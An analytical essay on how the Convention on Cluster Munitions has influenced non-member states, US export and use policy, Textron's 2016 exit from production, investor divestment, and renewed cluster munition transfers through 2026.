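# How the Convention on Cluster Munitions has affected countries outside it and the arms industry

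## The treaty and the US rules that came before and after it, 2001 to 2011

The Convention on Cluster Munitions forbids its members to use, produce, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions. These are bombs, shells, rockets and missiles that open in the air and scatter many smaller explosives, called submunitions. The Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) adopted the text in Dublin on 30 May 2008. Ninety-four states signed it that December, and it entered into force on 1 August 2010. The United States, Russia, China, Israel, India and Pakistan stayed out of the negotiations and never joined.

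A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so the Convention placed no legal duty on countries that did not join or on the companies that arm them. Its supporters still expected it to change their conduct by creating a stigma strong enough to discourage using, making, selling or financing cluster munitions, even where this is legal. Whether it did depends partly on timing. The Pentagon set a reliability standard for new submunitions in January 2001 and Congress restricted exports in December 2007, both before the treaty existed, so the treaty cannot have caused either step.

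### How the weapon works, and why it goes on killing

A cluster munition releases a few dozen to several hundred submunitions above its target. They spread as they fall and explode when they land. Armed forces like the weapon because a few aircraft or guns can cover a large area with it. Riordan's *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a 2014 note for the UN's legal library, gives the example of an airstrip. One big bomb leaves a single crater that a repair crew can fill quickly, while a cluster strike may leave hundreds and take days to repair. The spread also endangers anyone who lives near the target.

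The second danger comes from submunitions that fail to explode. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019), a briefing for the US Congress, explains that many have simple mechanical fuzes that arm according to how fast the submunition spins. Mud, branches, old age or an awkward landing can stop the fuze from working. The dud still holds its explosive and may go off when a farmer or a child disturbs it. Most older types have no self-destruct mechanism, so the hazard lasts for decades. In Laos, which the United States bombed in the 1960s and 1970s, the Red Cross estimates that 9 to 27 million unexploded submunitions remained after the war. They have caused more than 10,000 civilian casualties, according to the 2024 edition of *Cluster Munitions*.

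The number of duds a strike leaves depends on the dud rate, the share of submunitions that fail to explode, and estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten or more. The M26, an American artillery rocket, carries 644 submunitions. One launcher can fire twelve of these rockets in under a minute, which puts 7,728 submunitions on the ground.

| Dud rate | Whose figure | Duds from twelve rockets |
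|---|---|---|
| 1% | The Pentagon's goal since 2001 | 77 |
| 2 to 5% | Manufacturers | 155 to 386 |
| 10 to 30% | Clearance workers | 773 to 2,318 |

Human Rights Watch's *Time to Take Stock* (2005) cites a Pentagon dud rate of 5% for the M26 and a rate of 16 to 23% from an earlier study. At the higher rates, the same twelve rockets would leave 1,236 to 1,777 duds.

The figure of 77 duds per volley at a 1% failure rate comes from *Munitions System Reliability*, a September 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The report used it to warn that high reliability alone would not solve the problem of duds. The board thought a 5% failure rate was more likely, and calculated that six launchers firing two volleys each would then leave 4,636 duds across three square kilometres. A demining unit of 300 people would need about five years to clear them.

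Even a submunition with a 1% dud rate in tests may fail more often in combat. Israel's M85 had an advertised dud rate of 1% but a rate of 10% in Lebanon in 2006, the legal scholar Bonnie Docherty told Inter Press Service, in a report carried by Common Dreams as *Cluster Bomb Treaty's Moral Force May Deter US*. Much of the later dispute between the United States and the Convention's supporters was about this gap. The United States wanted a better fuze, but the treaty's drafters no longer trusted the stated dud rates.

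### What the Convention bans, and what it lets through

Article 1 obliges members "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain or transfer cluster munitions, or to assist anyone else in doing so. The ban applies however low a weapon's dud rate is. Members have eight years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear contaminated land, though both deadlines can be extended.

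Design can. Article 2 defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition that disperses explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each, and then excludes any munition that has all five of these features:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
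- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, such as a battery that runs out and leaves the fuze dead.

The first three requirements limit the area that a strike covers, and the last two limit the number of duds. Very few weapons meet all five. *Breaking New Ground* (Docherty 2009) names the German SMArt-155 and the French and Swedish BONUS, which are artillery shells with two submunitions each, and an American shell that was already out of production.

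The sensor-fuzed weapon is not exempt from the treaty's ban, because it holds ten submunitions and an exempt munition must hold fewer than ten. It is an air-dropped American munition, made by Textron and designated CBU-97 or, with a guidance kit, CBU-105. Each submunition carries four puck-sized charges with infrared sensors to detect vehicles and a mechanism that destroys the charge if it detects none. Counting the charges instead of the submunitions gives forty. A munition must meet all five conditions to be exempt, so meeting the other four would not be enough.

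The 2024 briefing from the Congressional Research Service describes the exemption as covering munitions that can engage a single target "or" submunitions with a self-destruction or self-deactivating feature, and concludes that it "seemingly permits" sensor-fuzed submunitions. In fact, a weapon must meet all of these conditions, as well as limits on number and weight that the briefing leaves out. The German shell meets them, but the American bomb does not. The mistake matters commercially because Washington halted delivery of that bomb to Saudi Arabia in 2016.

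### Article 21 and the allies of non-parties

Most of the Convention concerns what members do themselves. Article 21 concerns their dealings with everyone else, and it pulls in two directions.

The first two paragraphs of Article 21 require each member to encourage other states to join, to tell non-members it cooperates with militarily about its obligations, to promote the treaty's norms, and to make its "best efforts" to discourage non-members from using cluster munitions. Docherty calls this the first binding duty of its kind in a weapons treaty. In principle, it obliges US allies such as Britain, Germany and Japan to keep urging the United States not to use these weapons.

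Paragraph 3 allows members to take part in military operations with non-parties that might use cluster munitions. Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom had worried most about this in the negotiations, and the United States had pressed its allies to secure this permission. Under paragraph 4, a member still may not make or acquire cluster munitions, stockpile, transfer or use them itself, or expressly request their use where the choice of munition is "within its exclusive control".

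Lawyers disagree about what those two paragraphs together allow. Some governments read the list in paragraph 4 as complete, which would let a member help an ally during joint operations in any way not listed. They could also argue that a member may host an ally's stockpile, since the text forbids only stockpiling by the member "itself". Docherty, who lobbied for a strong treaty on behalf of Human Rights Watch, replies that one article cannot sensibly require states to discourage use and also permit them to assist with it. Her reading fits the treaty's purpose better. Still, it is hard to dispute Riordan's narrower practical point that soldiers who call for an ally's air support can seldom choose what the aircraft drop.

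The compromise made it easier for the United States to stay outside the treaty. American officials had feared that early drafts would disrupt NATO operations, but the final text allowed the United States to keep its cluster munitions and still operate in coalitions with countries that joined. That left persuasion as the way to change American policy, and Docherty predicted that stigma and pressure from allies might end American use and make the dispute over assistance moot.

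### The American steps in order

On 10 January 2001 William Cohen, in his last days as US defense secretary, signed a memo on submunition reliability. Duds in the Gulf and Kosovo had shown the scale of the problem. According to *A Viewpoint from OSD* (Melita, 2001), a Pentagon briefing to fuze manufacturers that April, the Pentagon wanted submunitions entering full-rate production from fiscal 2005, which began in October 2004, to work at least 99% of the time. The reasons Melita listed included combat effectiveness, the safety of friendly troops, and the safety of peacekeepers and civilians after a war. The Pentagon chose 99% as an engineering judgement, since no available technology could deliver 100%.

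The memo did not require changes to the existing arsenal, and Melita told the manufacturers that the Pentagon did not intend to retrofit it. Human Rights Watch, using a Pentagon report from October 2004, counted 728.5 million submunitions in that arsenal, of which only 30,990 had self-destruct devices. The Pentagon expected to still have 480 million of the old submunitions in 2011. A waiver could also exempt new purchases from the standard.

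US buying and use of cluster munitions had both begun to fall before the treaty opened for signature. Inter Press Service reported in 2008 that manufacturers could not meet the memo's standard and that the United States had been "virtually incapable" of buying new cluster bombs for three years. The claim about buying is overstated, since the budget request for fiscal 2006 included money for 332 sensor-fuzed weapons. But the same request also shifted some rockets to unitary warheads, which carry a single charge and no submunitions, and a State Department official said in May 2008 that American forces had not used cluster munitions since the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

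Congress first tried to restrict cluster munitions in 2006, when Senators Patrick Leahy and Dianne Feinstein proposed an amendment to limit both use and exports. The Senate rejected it by 70 votes to 30. The vote followed Israel's war with Hezbollah in Lebanon, in which Israel fired up to four million submunitions, most of them in the last three days. Common Dreams' *Will U.S. Finally End Cluster Bomb Exports?* (2007) blamed the defeat on that timing. But the news agency IPS credited outrage over the same war with prompting the export limit that passed a year later.

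The limit became law on 26 December 2007, in section 646(b) of the U.S. Congress' *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2008* (2007). For one fiscal year it barred military assistance, export licences, sales and transfers involving cluster munitions unless the deal met two conditions. The submunitions had to have a "99 percent or higher tested rate", and the agreement with the buyer had to confine the weapons to clearly defined military targets and rule out use "where civilians are known to be present". The first condition applied Cohen's standard for Pentagon purchases to exports. The section did not restrict what American forces could do with their own stocks.

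The export limit came five months before the Convention but after the campaign for a treaty had begun. Norway launched the negotiations, known as the Oslo Process, in November 2006, and in February 2007 forty-six states committed themselves to a ban by the end of 2008. This diplomatic pressure may well have helped the senators, but the treaty had no legal force yet.

The Convention was adopted on 30 May 2008. On 19 June, Defense Secretary Robert Gates signed a new US policy, which the Pentagon announced in early July. It rejected a ban and called cluster munitions legitimate weapons. After 2018, American forces were to use only those that left less than 1% of their submunitions unexploded, with no waivers. Until then, using a less reliable type required approval from a combatant commander, one of the senior officers who run US operations in a region. Gates also ordered the services to start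 reducing stocks that failed the standard. The policy let them transfer those stocks to foreign governments that promised not to use them after 2018, so far as US law permitted, but the export limit allowed few such transfers.

In December 2008 the Army decided to stop buying a rocket warhead with a dud rate of up to 5%. The Gates policy would have made any such warhead unusable within about ten years. That is enough to explain the decision without the treaty, which other governments were signing in Oslo the same month. In March 2009 Congress renewed the export limit. Human Rights Watch's *US Congress Bans Cluster Bomb Exports* (2009) described the new version as permanent, and Leahy hoped it would push the Pentagon to review its policy again.

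### Two readings of the Gates memo

Press reports treated the memo as a concession. Fox News' *Pentagon to Change Cluster Bomb Policy Amid Pressure* opened by describing growing international pressure on the Pentagon and noted that many NATO partners had just adopted a ban. Leahy saw the memo as a retreat, saying that Cohen had called for a similar reduction by 2005 and that the Bush administration's "new" policy was to wait another ten years.

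Leahy was right about the number, which weakens any claim that the treaty gave the United States its 1% standard, but he was less exact about what the two memos covered. Cohen's memo applied the standard to new submunitions and left hundreds of millions of old ones available indefinitely. Gates's memo extended it to use, and therefore to the old stock. It set the first end date for using those weapons but allowed a very long time to comply.

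The Pentagon's own account suggests that the extension was partly a response to the treaty. According to Miles (2008), in *New Cluster Bomb Policy Aims to Reduce Collateral Damage*, a story from the military's press service, officials saw the policy as a viable alternative to the ban agreed in Dublin and meant to use it in talks then under way at the UN. But she also reported that the policy came out of a year-long review, which would have started in about mid-2007, a few months after the Oslo Process began and well before the Dublin text. The most likely explanation is that the movement towards a ban influenced the memo's timing and perhaps its deadline, but not its standard, which was seven years old.

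### The rule the non-parties could not agree on

The UN talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members include the major military powers and decide by consensus. Its members began discussing cluster munitions in 2001. In 2003 they adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war, which dealt with duds of all kinds but did not restrict any weapon. In November 2006 they failed to agree even to negotiate on cluster munitions, which led Norway to start a separate process.

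A year later, with that process under way, they changed their minds and agreed to negotiate. The United States entered the 2008 round hoping for a result by the end of the year, but there was none. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Limits Clusters; Global Efforts Ongoing* reported low expectations for the session scheduled for April 2009. The talks continued after that session, and in August 2010 the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2010) considered a draft that defined the weapon in almost the Convention's words, though without its 20-kilogram ceiling. The members tried one last time at their review conference in November 2011 and failed again.

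The draft was weaker than the Convention, which made it attractive to states outside the Convention. Docherty thought in 2009 that such a protocol might win over the United States and Russia. Campaigners and some of the Convention's signatories opposed it because they thought a second treaty that regulated cluster munitions would imply that some were acceptable and weaken the stigma against them. Many of these signatories also belonged to the CCW, where decisions required consensus, so each could block the protocol.

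States outside the convention kept negotiating a protocol for more than three years after Dublin, although a state indifferent to the new norm had no need of one. This suggests that at least some of them were uncomfortable having no rule at all. The evidence is clearest for the United States, which wanted international approval for its existing position that a reliable enough cluster munition is a lawful weapon. It did not get that approval. On 25 November 2011 the Obama administration announced that it would continue to follow the Gates policy, an internal Pentagon directive. A later administration could withdraw the directive without asking Congress or any ally, and one did so in 2017.

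## Exports, manufacturers and investors, 2009 to 2020

From 2008 the United States exported only one kind of cluster munition, Textron's sensor-fuzed weapon. US law barred the export of cluster munitions if more than 1% of their submunitions failed to explode, and in May 2011 the Pentagon's export agency described Textron's weapon as "the only cluster munition with a compliant submunition". For several years the law thus protected Textron's weapon from American competition. In 2016, after Saudi Arabia had used the weapon in Yemen, the United States stopped deliveries to the Saudis and Textron ended production. Campaigners credited the Convention and the investors who had shunned the company, but Textron gave other reasons.

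### A weapon for foreign buyers

The United States last budgeted money for new cluster munitions for its own use in 2007, according to Human Rights Watch (2016). Until then, the US Air Force had been the main customer for Textron's cluster bombs, according to a profile of the company by PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns against investment in cluster munitions. Textron reported in 2014 that it had supplied more than 7,900 of these bombs.

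New orders now had to come from abroad. *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production* (Abramson and Jensen, 2016) lists deals with India, Oman, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates from 2007 onwards. India's order of February 2011 was worth $257 million. None of these buyers had joined the Convention, so it did not stop them from buying, but the US government had to approve each sale.

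On 20 August 2013 the Pentagon announced a $641 million contract for Textron to make 1,300 CBU-105s for Saudi Arabia. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *US Export of Cluster Bombs to Saudi Arabia* (2013) conceded that the 1% rule allowed the deal, but noted that three months earlier the United States and Saudi Arabia had both voted for a UN resolution condemning Syria's use of cluster munitions.

The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Saudi Arabia* (2011), an earlier notice to Congress covering 404 of the bombs, shows how the government justified such a sale. Officials stated that the weapon would leave no more than 1% of its ordnance unexploded "after arming". Saudi Arabia would also have to make the promise about targets and civilians that the export law required. The notice listed Saudi Arabia's intended targets, including bunkers, armoured vehicles and "personnel", but Textron's spokesman,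 David Sylvestre, later said the weapons "are not intended to target human beings at all".

### Duds in Yemen

A Saudi-led coalition began bombing Houthi forces in Yemen on 26 March 2015. By May 2016 Human Rights Watch (2016) had documented at least six airstrikes with the sensor-fuzed weapon. After three of them, submunitions lay on the ground with explosive charges still attached, though each submunition should have released its four charges in the air.

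The clearest case is a strike on 15 February 2016 near a cement factory in Amran, north of the capital. Workers photographed three failed submunitions, one with all four charges attached and two with two each. A ninth charge lay loose on the ground. Each bomb carries forty charges, so at a dud rate of 1% it would normally take more than twenty bombs to leave nine duds. The investigators reported finding one bomb casing. The photographs are hard to reconcile with a 1% dud rate, although the investigators could not calculate a failure rate for the whole campaign because nobody outside the coalition knew how many bombs it had dropped.

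The remnants do not prove that the sale broke the law. The export rule allowed no more than 1% unexploded ordnance across the weapon's intended operating conditions, but it counted only submunitions that had armed. A submunition that lands without releasing its charges may never have armed, in which case it would not count towards the 1%. Textron's chief executive instead argued that the remnants had worked "exactly as designed", because a charge that found no vehicle had disarmed itself on the ground. That might account for the loose charge, but not for the eight that never separated. Human Rights Watch replied that the Pentagon's own policy counts self-deactivated submunitions as unexploded ordnance. Villagers cannot tell whether a charge is safe, and in one village a boy of about ten tried to hand one to the researchers.

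The Saudis' promise about civilians looked doubtful too. A strike on the port of Hodaida in December 2015 injured a woman and two children in their homes. Human Rights Watch found no sign of armoured vehicles at any of the sites it documented.

Saudi Arabia admitted using the weapon once, in April 2015, and maintained that the Convention did not cover it. The United Arab Emirates, a coalition member that owned the same bomb, told campaigners in April 2016 that it was not using the bomb in Yemen because the Convention bans it, although the treaty did not bind the Emirates. Yet the country had ordered the bombs in 2007 and accepted delivery in June 2010, two years after governments adopted the ban. The norm seems to have affected what the Emirates would admit to using more than their willingness to own the bombs.

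### The hold, the vote and Textron's exit

On 27 May 2016 *Foreign Policy* reported that the White House had blocked further transfers of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia. Human Rights Watch independently confirmed the report. The administration made no announcement, and officials refused to say how many of the 1,300 bombs, all due by the end of 2015, had already arrived. An unnamed official explained the decision by citing reports that the coalition had used the weapons "in areas in which civilians are alleged to have been present", wording that closely follows the export law. The quotation appeared in a *Foreign Policy* story that the Las Vegas Review-Journal reprinted as *Last US cluster bomb maker ending production*.

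The hold applied to one buyer, and the White House could lift it at any time. Representative John Conyers tried to make it more durable with an amendment to the defence spending bill that would have barred using the bill's funds to transfer any cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia (Conyers (2016), *Amendment to H.R. 5293, as Reported*). On 16 June the House rejected it by 216 votes to 204. According to The Intercept's *Worried About “Stigmatizing” Cluster Bombs, House Approves More Sales to Saudi Arabia* (2016), 200 Republicans and 16 Democrats voted against it. One of them, John Delaney, later told the House that he had voted no by mistake (Delaney (2016), *Personal Explanation*).

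The Obama administration opposed the amendment even though it had already paused sales of the weapon to one customer. Rodney Frelinghuysen, the Republican who managed the bill, relayed the Pentagon's objection that the measure "would stigmatize cluster munitions, which are legitimate weapons with clear military utility". The Pentagon accepted the pause but did not want Congress to single out the weapon in law, which suggests that its officials thought stigma could do serious harm.

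On 30 August, Textron announced in its *Form 8-K* (2016), a notice to the US financial regulator, that it would "discontinue production of its sensor-fuzed weapon product, in light of reduced orders". Sales had relied on foreign customers, and so had needed approval from the executive branch and Congress. The company added, "The current political environment has made it difficult to obtain these approvals." It expected charges of $110 million to $140 million, but these covered a wider reorganisation that also merged two of its businesses making industrial vehicles and lawn equipment.

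The Textron unit that made the weapon, Weapons and Sensors, had revenue of $282 million in 2016, about 2% of the company's total, according to Textron's annual report, *Form 10-K*. The unit's revenue had risen from $255 million in 2015, but the order backlog of Textron's defence division fell by 21% in 2016, partly because Weapons and Sensors delivered more than customers ordered.

Textron planned to stop production by the end of March 2017 and made its last delivery in the second quarter of that year. In 2018 it still held contracts to support the American stock of the weapon and to help India's air force with flight tests. Sylvestre had called the weapon "an important program for us" in early 2016, according to the Rhode Island blog Progressive Charlestown (2016). Defense Mirror's *Textron To Stop Manufacturing Cluster Bombs* (2016) reports that he still described it as smart, reliable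 and lawful when the company decided to stop making it.

### How divestment was meant to work

Campaigners had been trying to turn Textron's lenders and shareholders against cluster munitions since 2009. They argue that the Convention's ban on assisting with any prohibited activity covers financing a producer, because production requires money. PAX's *Key Findings* (2016) concedes that the Convention does not explicitly mention investment. By 2016, ten of the 119 countries that had signed or joined had passed laws against some forms of investment in producers, and another 28 had stated that the Convention prohibits such investment or can be read that way. Belgium passed the first of these laws in 2007, so even this part of the campaign began before the Convention existed.

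Banks and pension funds responded with exclusion lists, which name companies they will not finance or hold. PAX checked these policies and published three lists: a "Red Flag List" of producers, a "Hall of Shame" of their investors and a "Hall of Fame" of institutions that excluded producers without exception. PAX counted all the finance a company received, including money for unrelated products. Beenes and Uiterwaal (2018) defend this in *Worldwide Investments in cluster munitions*, arguing that a company can move money between product lines, so a loan meant for business jets could free other funds for bombs.

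Divestment puts pressure on a company only indirectly, because a fund sells its shares to another investor and the company loses no cash. The company is affected if so many investors refuse to buy its shares or lend to it that its share price falls or borrowing becomes more expensive, or if managers grow tired of defending the product. The campaign therefore depended on investors with enough money taking part, and most of the money was in countries outside the treaty.

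| PAX's count | June 2016 | December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Producers with known investors | 7 | 7 |
| Institutions investing in them | 158 | 88 |
| Of these, from countries that had joined the Convention | 20 | 7 |
| Amount invested | over $28 billion | $8.7 billion |
| Institutions with exclusion policies | 84 | 110 |
| States with laws against investment | 10 | 11 |

PAX attributes the small number of investors from member countries to the Convention. The Convention is probably part of the reason, since all 84 institutions with exclusion policies in 2016 came from member countries. But investors also tend to finance companies in their own countries. All seven producers in 2016 were American, Chinese or South Korean, and so were 129 of the 158 investors.

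Many of the policies had gaps, commonly exceptions for index funds, which hold every company in a market index, and for funds run for other people. Barclays, Credit Suisse and Deutsche Bank each had an exclusion policy and still appeared among the investors. PAX listed shareholders and bondholders only above a threshold, which was 1% for American companies and 0.1% for Asian ones. Between 2014 and 2016, 34 institutions left the list and 44 joined. Of those that left, 21 did so by falling below the threshold, in most cases by selling just enough to get under it.

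PAX found that 49 institutions had nearly $12.5 billion invested in Textron between June 2012 and April 2016. This figure covers finance for the whole company, including its aircraft and golf cart businesses. It does not show how much went to the bomb, how many investors had refused to hold the shares, or whether their refusal cost the company anything. The company's own pension fund, with $998 million, was among the ten largest investors in PAX's study. If anything, the total suggests that pressure from investors was weak. In June 2016, PAX wrote that producers "still have no problem financing their activities", but after Textron's announcement that August, it concluded that pressure from the financial sector appeared to have influenced the decision.

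Carter Copeland, an analyst at Barclays, told clients that Textron's cluster munition had limited the "ownability" of the company's shares among foreign funds, largely because of how those funds interpreted weapons treaties. He said that ending production could bring in more European investors. His note shows that funds did exclude Textron, many of them because of the treaty. It also shows that Textron could benefit from ending production, but not that this benefit persuaded its managers.

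Beenes and Uiterwaal explain that much of the large drop in investment by 2018 came from removing two American companies from the list after they had stopped production. Investors had not moved most of the money. PAX's count of 110 exclusion policies dates from before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which led some European investors to reconsider their rules on arms companies, so it does not show how many of those policies still hold.

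### Other manufacturers

Singapore Technologies Engineering offers better evidence that investors can influence producers. It was the only producer of cluster munitions in Singapore, which has not joined the Convention. In November 2015 the company announced that it no longer designed, made or sold cluster munitions or their key components. According to Human Rights Watch, its president cited investors as a reason, saying they had repeatedly asked where the company stood on making weapons that international law bans. It is unclear how much business the company gave up, and dropping a product costs less if it has few buyers.

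The exit of Orbital ATK, the other American company, is weaker evidence of the campaign's influence. Orbital ATK made a key component of Textron's bomb and delivered the last one to Textron in 2016, according to PAX's *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production*. Textron was ending production of the bomb, so Orbital ATK had little reason to keep making the part. It wrote to PAX and several investors about its decision and declared publicly that cluster munitions have no place in a modern army's arsenal, so it evidently saw some value in being known to have stopped. Still, the two companies' exits are not separate successes for the campaign, because both were from production of the same weapon.

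PAX could find no outside investors in the Israeli producer IMI Systems. In 2018, Elbit Systems, an Israeli company that did have outside investors, was about to take over IMI. PAX urged those investors to sell unless Elbit announced that it would end IMI's production of cluster munitions.

In 2018 PAX added Avibras of Brazil, Bharat Dynamics of India and LIG Nex1 of South Korea to its list of cluster munition producers. Hanwha and Poongsan of South Korea and two Chinese companies remained on the list. All seven companies were based in countries outside the Convention, whose armed forces could still buy the weapons legally.

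### Why Textron stopped

Textron's statements support two explanations, falling orders and the difficulty of getting sales approved. The two overlap, since a foreign customer cannot buy a weapon that the US government will not approve for export. But weak demand was partly independent of the approval problem. The United States had stopped buying nine years earlier, before the Convention existed. The 2016 hold applied only to Saudi Arabia, and Textron would have had less reason to close the whole line if India, South Korea or others had been placing enough orders. Buyers also had alternatives. Byron Callan, an analyst quoted by Defense Daily, expected the United States and its allies to keep needing a similar weapon but to prefer a single munition for export, such as Raytheon's Small Diameter Bomb.

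The export law did not forbid the sales. For years it had helped Textron, whose bomb was the only American cluster munition that could be sold abroad under it. But the law also set conditions on how the weapon could be used, and the strikes in Yemen raised doubts about whether Saudi Arabia was meeting them. The official who explained the hold cited those conditions, which are older than the Convention.

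Pressure from investors explains the timing of Textron's exit less well. PAX had listed the company as a producer since 2009, yet it kept selling the bomb for seven years. The new event in 2016 was the White House hold, three months before the exit. The filing does not mention investors, though a company might not advertise that some funds refused to own its shares. Investors probably played a secondary role, in that the prospect of more European shareholders made a small product line easier to abandon once orders had dried up.

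The case for stigma rests on the White House's decision to withhold only cluster bombs, although coalition aircraft had also hit markets, factories and hospitals with other American weapons and some members of Congress wanted a complete arms embargo. *Foreign Policy* described the hold as the first concrete step Washington took to show its unease with the bombing. The 2007 export law can explain part of this decision, because it gave officials a specific rule for cluster bombs. But it did not oblige them to act, and they had approved the sale in 2013 over campaigners' objections. By 2016 Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International had evidence of duds and injured civilians, and could cite a treaty with 119 signatories when they presented it. Together, the evidence and the treaty probably made the "political environment" worse for Textron than the law alone would have done. The treaty's share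 of that effect is impossible to measure, because the evidence from Yemen would have embarrassed Washington even without it.

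## Reversal and renewed use, 2017 to 2026

Textron's exit left the United States without a manufacturer of cluster munitions, but the country still had a large stock of old ones. The Gates policy required it to stop using nearly all of them by the end of 2018. On 30 November 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan replaced that policy. The United States has since sent cluster munitions to Ukraine, ordered new ones from Israel and voted against the Convention at the UN. In the same period, Lithuania left the treaty, and Iran and Thailand fired cluster munitions at neighbours and rivals.

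### The Shanahan memo

Shanahan dropped both the 2018 deadline and Gates's absolute 1% rule. Combatant commanders may now approve less reliable types to "meet immediate warfighting demand", and may accept such weapons from other countries. The old stock stays in service until the Pentagon has enough reliable replacements, and it has no date for getting them. Senior officials told Human Rights Watch that the earlier deadline for removing the weapons from active stocks had been "an aspirational goal".

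Shanahan kept a standard for new purchases but allowed three ways to meet it, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States Cluster Munition Ban Policy*. No more than 1% of the submunitions may fail, or each submunition must have four listed technical features, or the munition must be one that the Convention does not ban. The third condition put the treaty's definition into a Pentagon purchasing rule. In April 2018 the Army ordered 1,250 Swedish BONUS shells, which fall outside the ban, for $71 million. But the Pentagon may still buy munitions that the Convention prohibits if they meet either of the first two conditions.

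Shanahan gave military reasons. Cluster munitions can hit massed formations, moving targets and targets whose exact position is unknown, and he argued that they may do less collateral damage than single large warheads. He wrote that the Pentagon had adopted the 2008 policy during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that since then rivals had developed ways to keep American forces at a distance and replacements had been underfunded for several years. He and Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, also cited a possible war with North Korea. On this account, the Pentagon withdrew the limit as it turned from fighting insurgents to planning for wars against large armies.

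The Gates policy nevertheless had a large effect before Shanahan cancelled it. According to a Pentagon letter of August 2017 seen by Human Rights Watch, the US military had destroyed 406.7 million submunitions since 2008 and had another 324.3 million out of active service awaiting disposal. The 29 members of the Convention that had finished destroying their stocks had eliminated about 175 million between them. The largest destruction programme therefore took place outside the treaty, under an internal directive, though many of the weapons were old and the military would have had to dispose of them eventually.

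### American shells for Ukraine

Russia used cluster munitions in Ukraine from the first day of its full-scale invasion, 24 February 2022, when a missile with a cluster warhead struck outside a hospital in Vuhledar. According to UN investigators, Ukraine also used them before it received any from the United States. On 7 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that it would send Ukraine 155 mm DPICM artillery shells, whose submunitions work against both people and armour.

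The shells did not meet the annual limit on exports, which was still in force. The Congressional Research Service explains that officials bypassed it using two sections of the Foreign Assistance Act. Section 506 lets the president give weapons from American stocks to a foreign country in an unforeseen emergency. Section 614 lets the president provide assistance regardless of other laws, after deciding that this is "important to the security interests of the United States". Secretary of State Antony Blinken, to whom Biden had delegated both powers, used section 614 for up to $122 million in assistance. His department acknowledged in a memorandum to Congress that the export limit would otherwise have applied. The stricter test cited by Human Rights Watch (2026), "vital" to US security, applies to sales, whereas these shells were gifts.

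The administration put the dud rate of the shells at no more than 2.35%, based on five Pentagon tests between 1998 and 2020, which is still more than twice what the export law allows. Human Rights Watch had earlier cited test results of 14 to 23% for the submunitions in this family of shells and rockets. A thousand shells with 72 submunitions each, the load of one of the two main American types, would leave about 1,700 duds at 2.35% and between 10,000 and 16,600 at the higher rates. The higher rates may not apply to the batches sent to Ukraine, but the tests also don't reproduce the effects of mud, trees and decades of storage.

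Ukraine promised in writing not to fire the shells into towns where civilians lived, to record where it used them and to clear the duds after the war. Its defence minister added that it would use them only on Ukrainian territory. Three months later a Pentagon spokeswoman said that Ukraine was using the shells responsibly and keeping track of where they went.

Officials first defended the transfer as a stopgap, because Ukraine was running out of ordinary shells and American factories could not make enough. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan expected to need the cluster shells for a period of months. But the transfers continued, and by April 2024 the State Department was giving Congress new reasons for them. It said that cluster munitions worked better than other ammunition against some targets and wore out fewer gun barrels. The United States also sent long-range missiles with cluster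 warheads, which Ukraine reportedly used to destroy nine Russian helicopters in October 2023. In September 2024 the United States announced a glide bomb that carries submunitions. Human Rights Watch counts at least seven transfers by October 2024, all in undisclosed quantities. Five letters to Congress between 16 October and 2 December 2024 covered up to $252 million more in cluster munitions.

On 13 July 2023 the House rejected a ban on sending cluster munitions to Ukraine by 276 votes to 147. In 2016 a ban on transfers to Saudi Arabia had failed by only 12 votes. Many members evidently judged the weapon by who was using it and against whom, whereas the Convention's supporters hold that no use is acceptable.

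The transfer also tested whether the Convention's members would meet their duty under Article 21 to discourage others from using cluster munitions. Spain said publicly that the United States should not send the weapons. Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan either supported the American decision or declined to criticise it, though some restated their general opposition to cluster munitions. Germany's president said that his country should not "block" the shipments. Some of these governments may have objected in private, but in public most of the allies the treaty relied on to persuade others put Ukraine's need for ammunition first.

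### Further breaks, 2024 to 2026

Lithuania's parliament voted on 18 July 2024 to leave the Convention, and when the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the treaty. The defence minister had told parliament that a country preparing to defend itself should not announce "which abilities it would not use". Lithuania's neighbours Latvia, Estonia and Poland had never joined, so they were not bound by the same restriction. Campaigners feared that other members would follow Lithuania, but by September 2026 none had completed a withdrawal, and Vanuatu's accession had brought the membership back to 112.

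In September 2025 the Pentagon signed a three-year contract with Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company, for XM1208 artillery shells. According to Human Rights Watch, press reports valued it at at least $210 million. The order ended a pause in American purchases that had lasted since 2007 and reversed the halt in production that Israel had announced in 2020. The contract also shows a limit of the divestment campaign, because a state-owned manufacturer has no private shareholders to persuade.

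Three months later the United States changed its vote on the UN resolution supporting the Convention, which member states have sponsored annually since 2015. It had previously abstained every year, explaining in 2015 that it did not accept that the treaty represented an "emerging norm" binding on others. On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly adopted that year's resolution, with only the United States and Russia voting against it. The Convention's secretariat records 138 votes in favour and 35 abstentions. The states in favour included 25 outside the treaty.

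Support slipped a little even apart from the American vote. In the General Assembly's disarmament committee, which votes before the full Assembly, 131 states backed the 2025 resolution, 2 opposed it and 41 abstained. A year earlier, the same committee recorded 139 in favour, 1 against and 38 abstaining (UN General Assembly First Committee, 2024). Lithuania, then still legally a member of the convention, was among those abstaining. The 25 supporters outside the convention show that approval of the ban extends beyond its members, but voting for the resolution does not oblige them to give up any weapons.

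On 6 August 2026 the State Department told Congress that it was "prepared to authorize" a Turkish plan to pass old cluster munitions to Ukraine. Türkiye had made some of them under American licence and needed permission to hand them on. The $256 million deal also included twelve rocket launchers.

| Munition | Number | Submunitions in each | Total submunitions |
|---|---|---|---|
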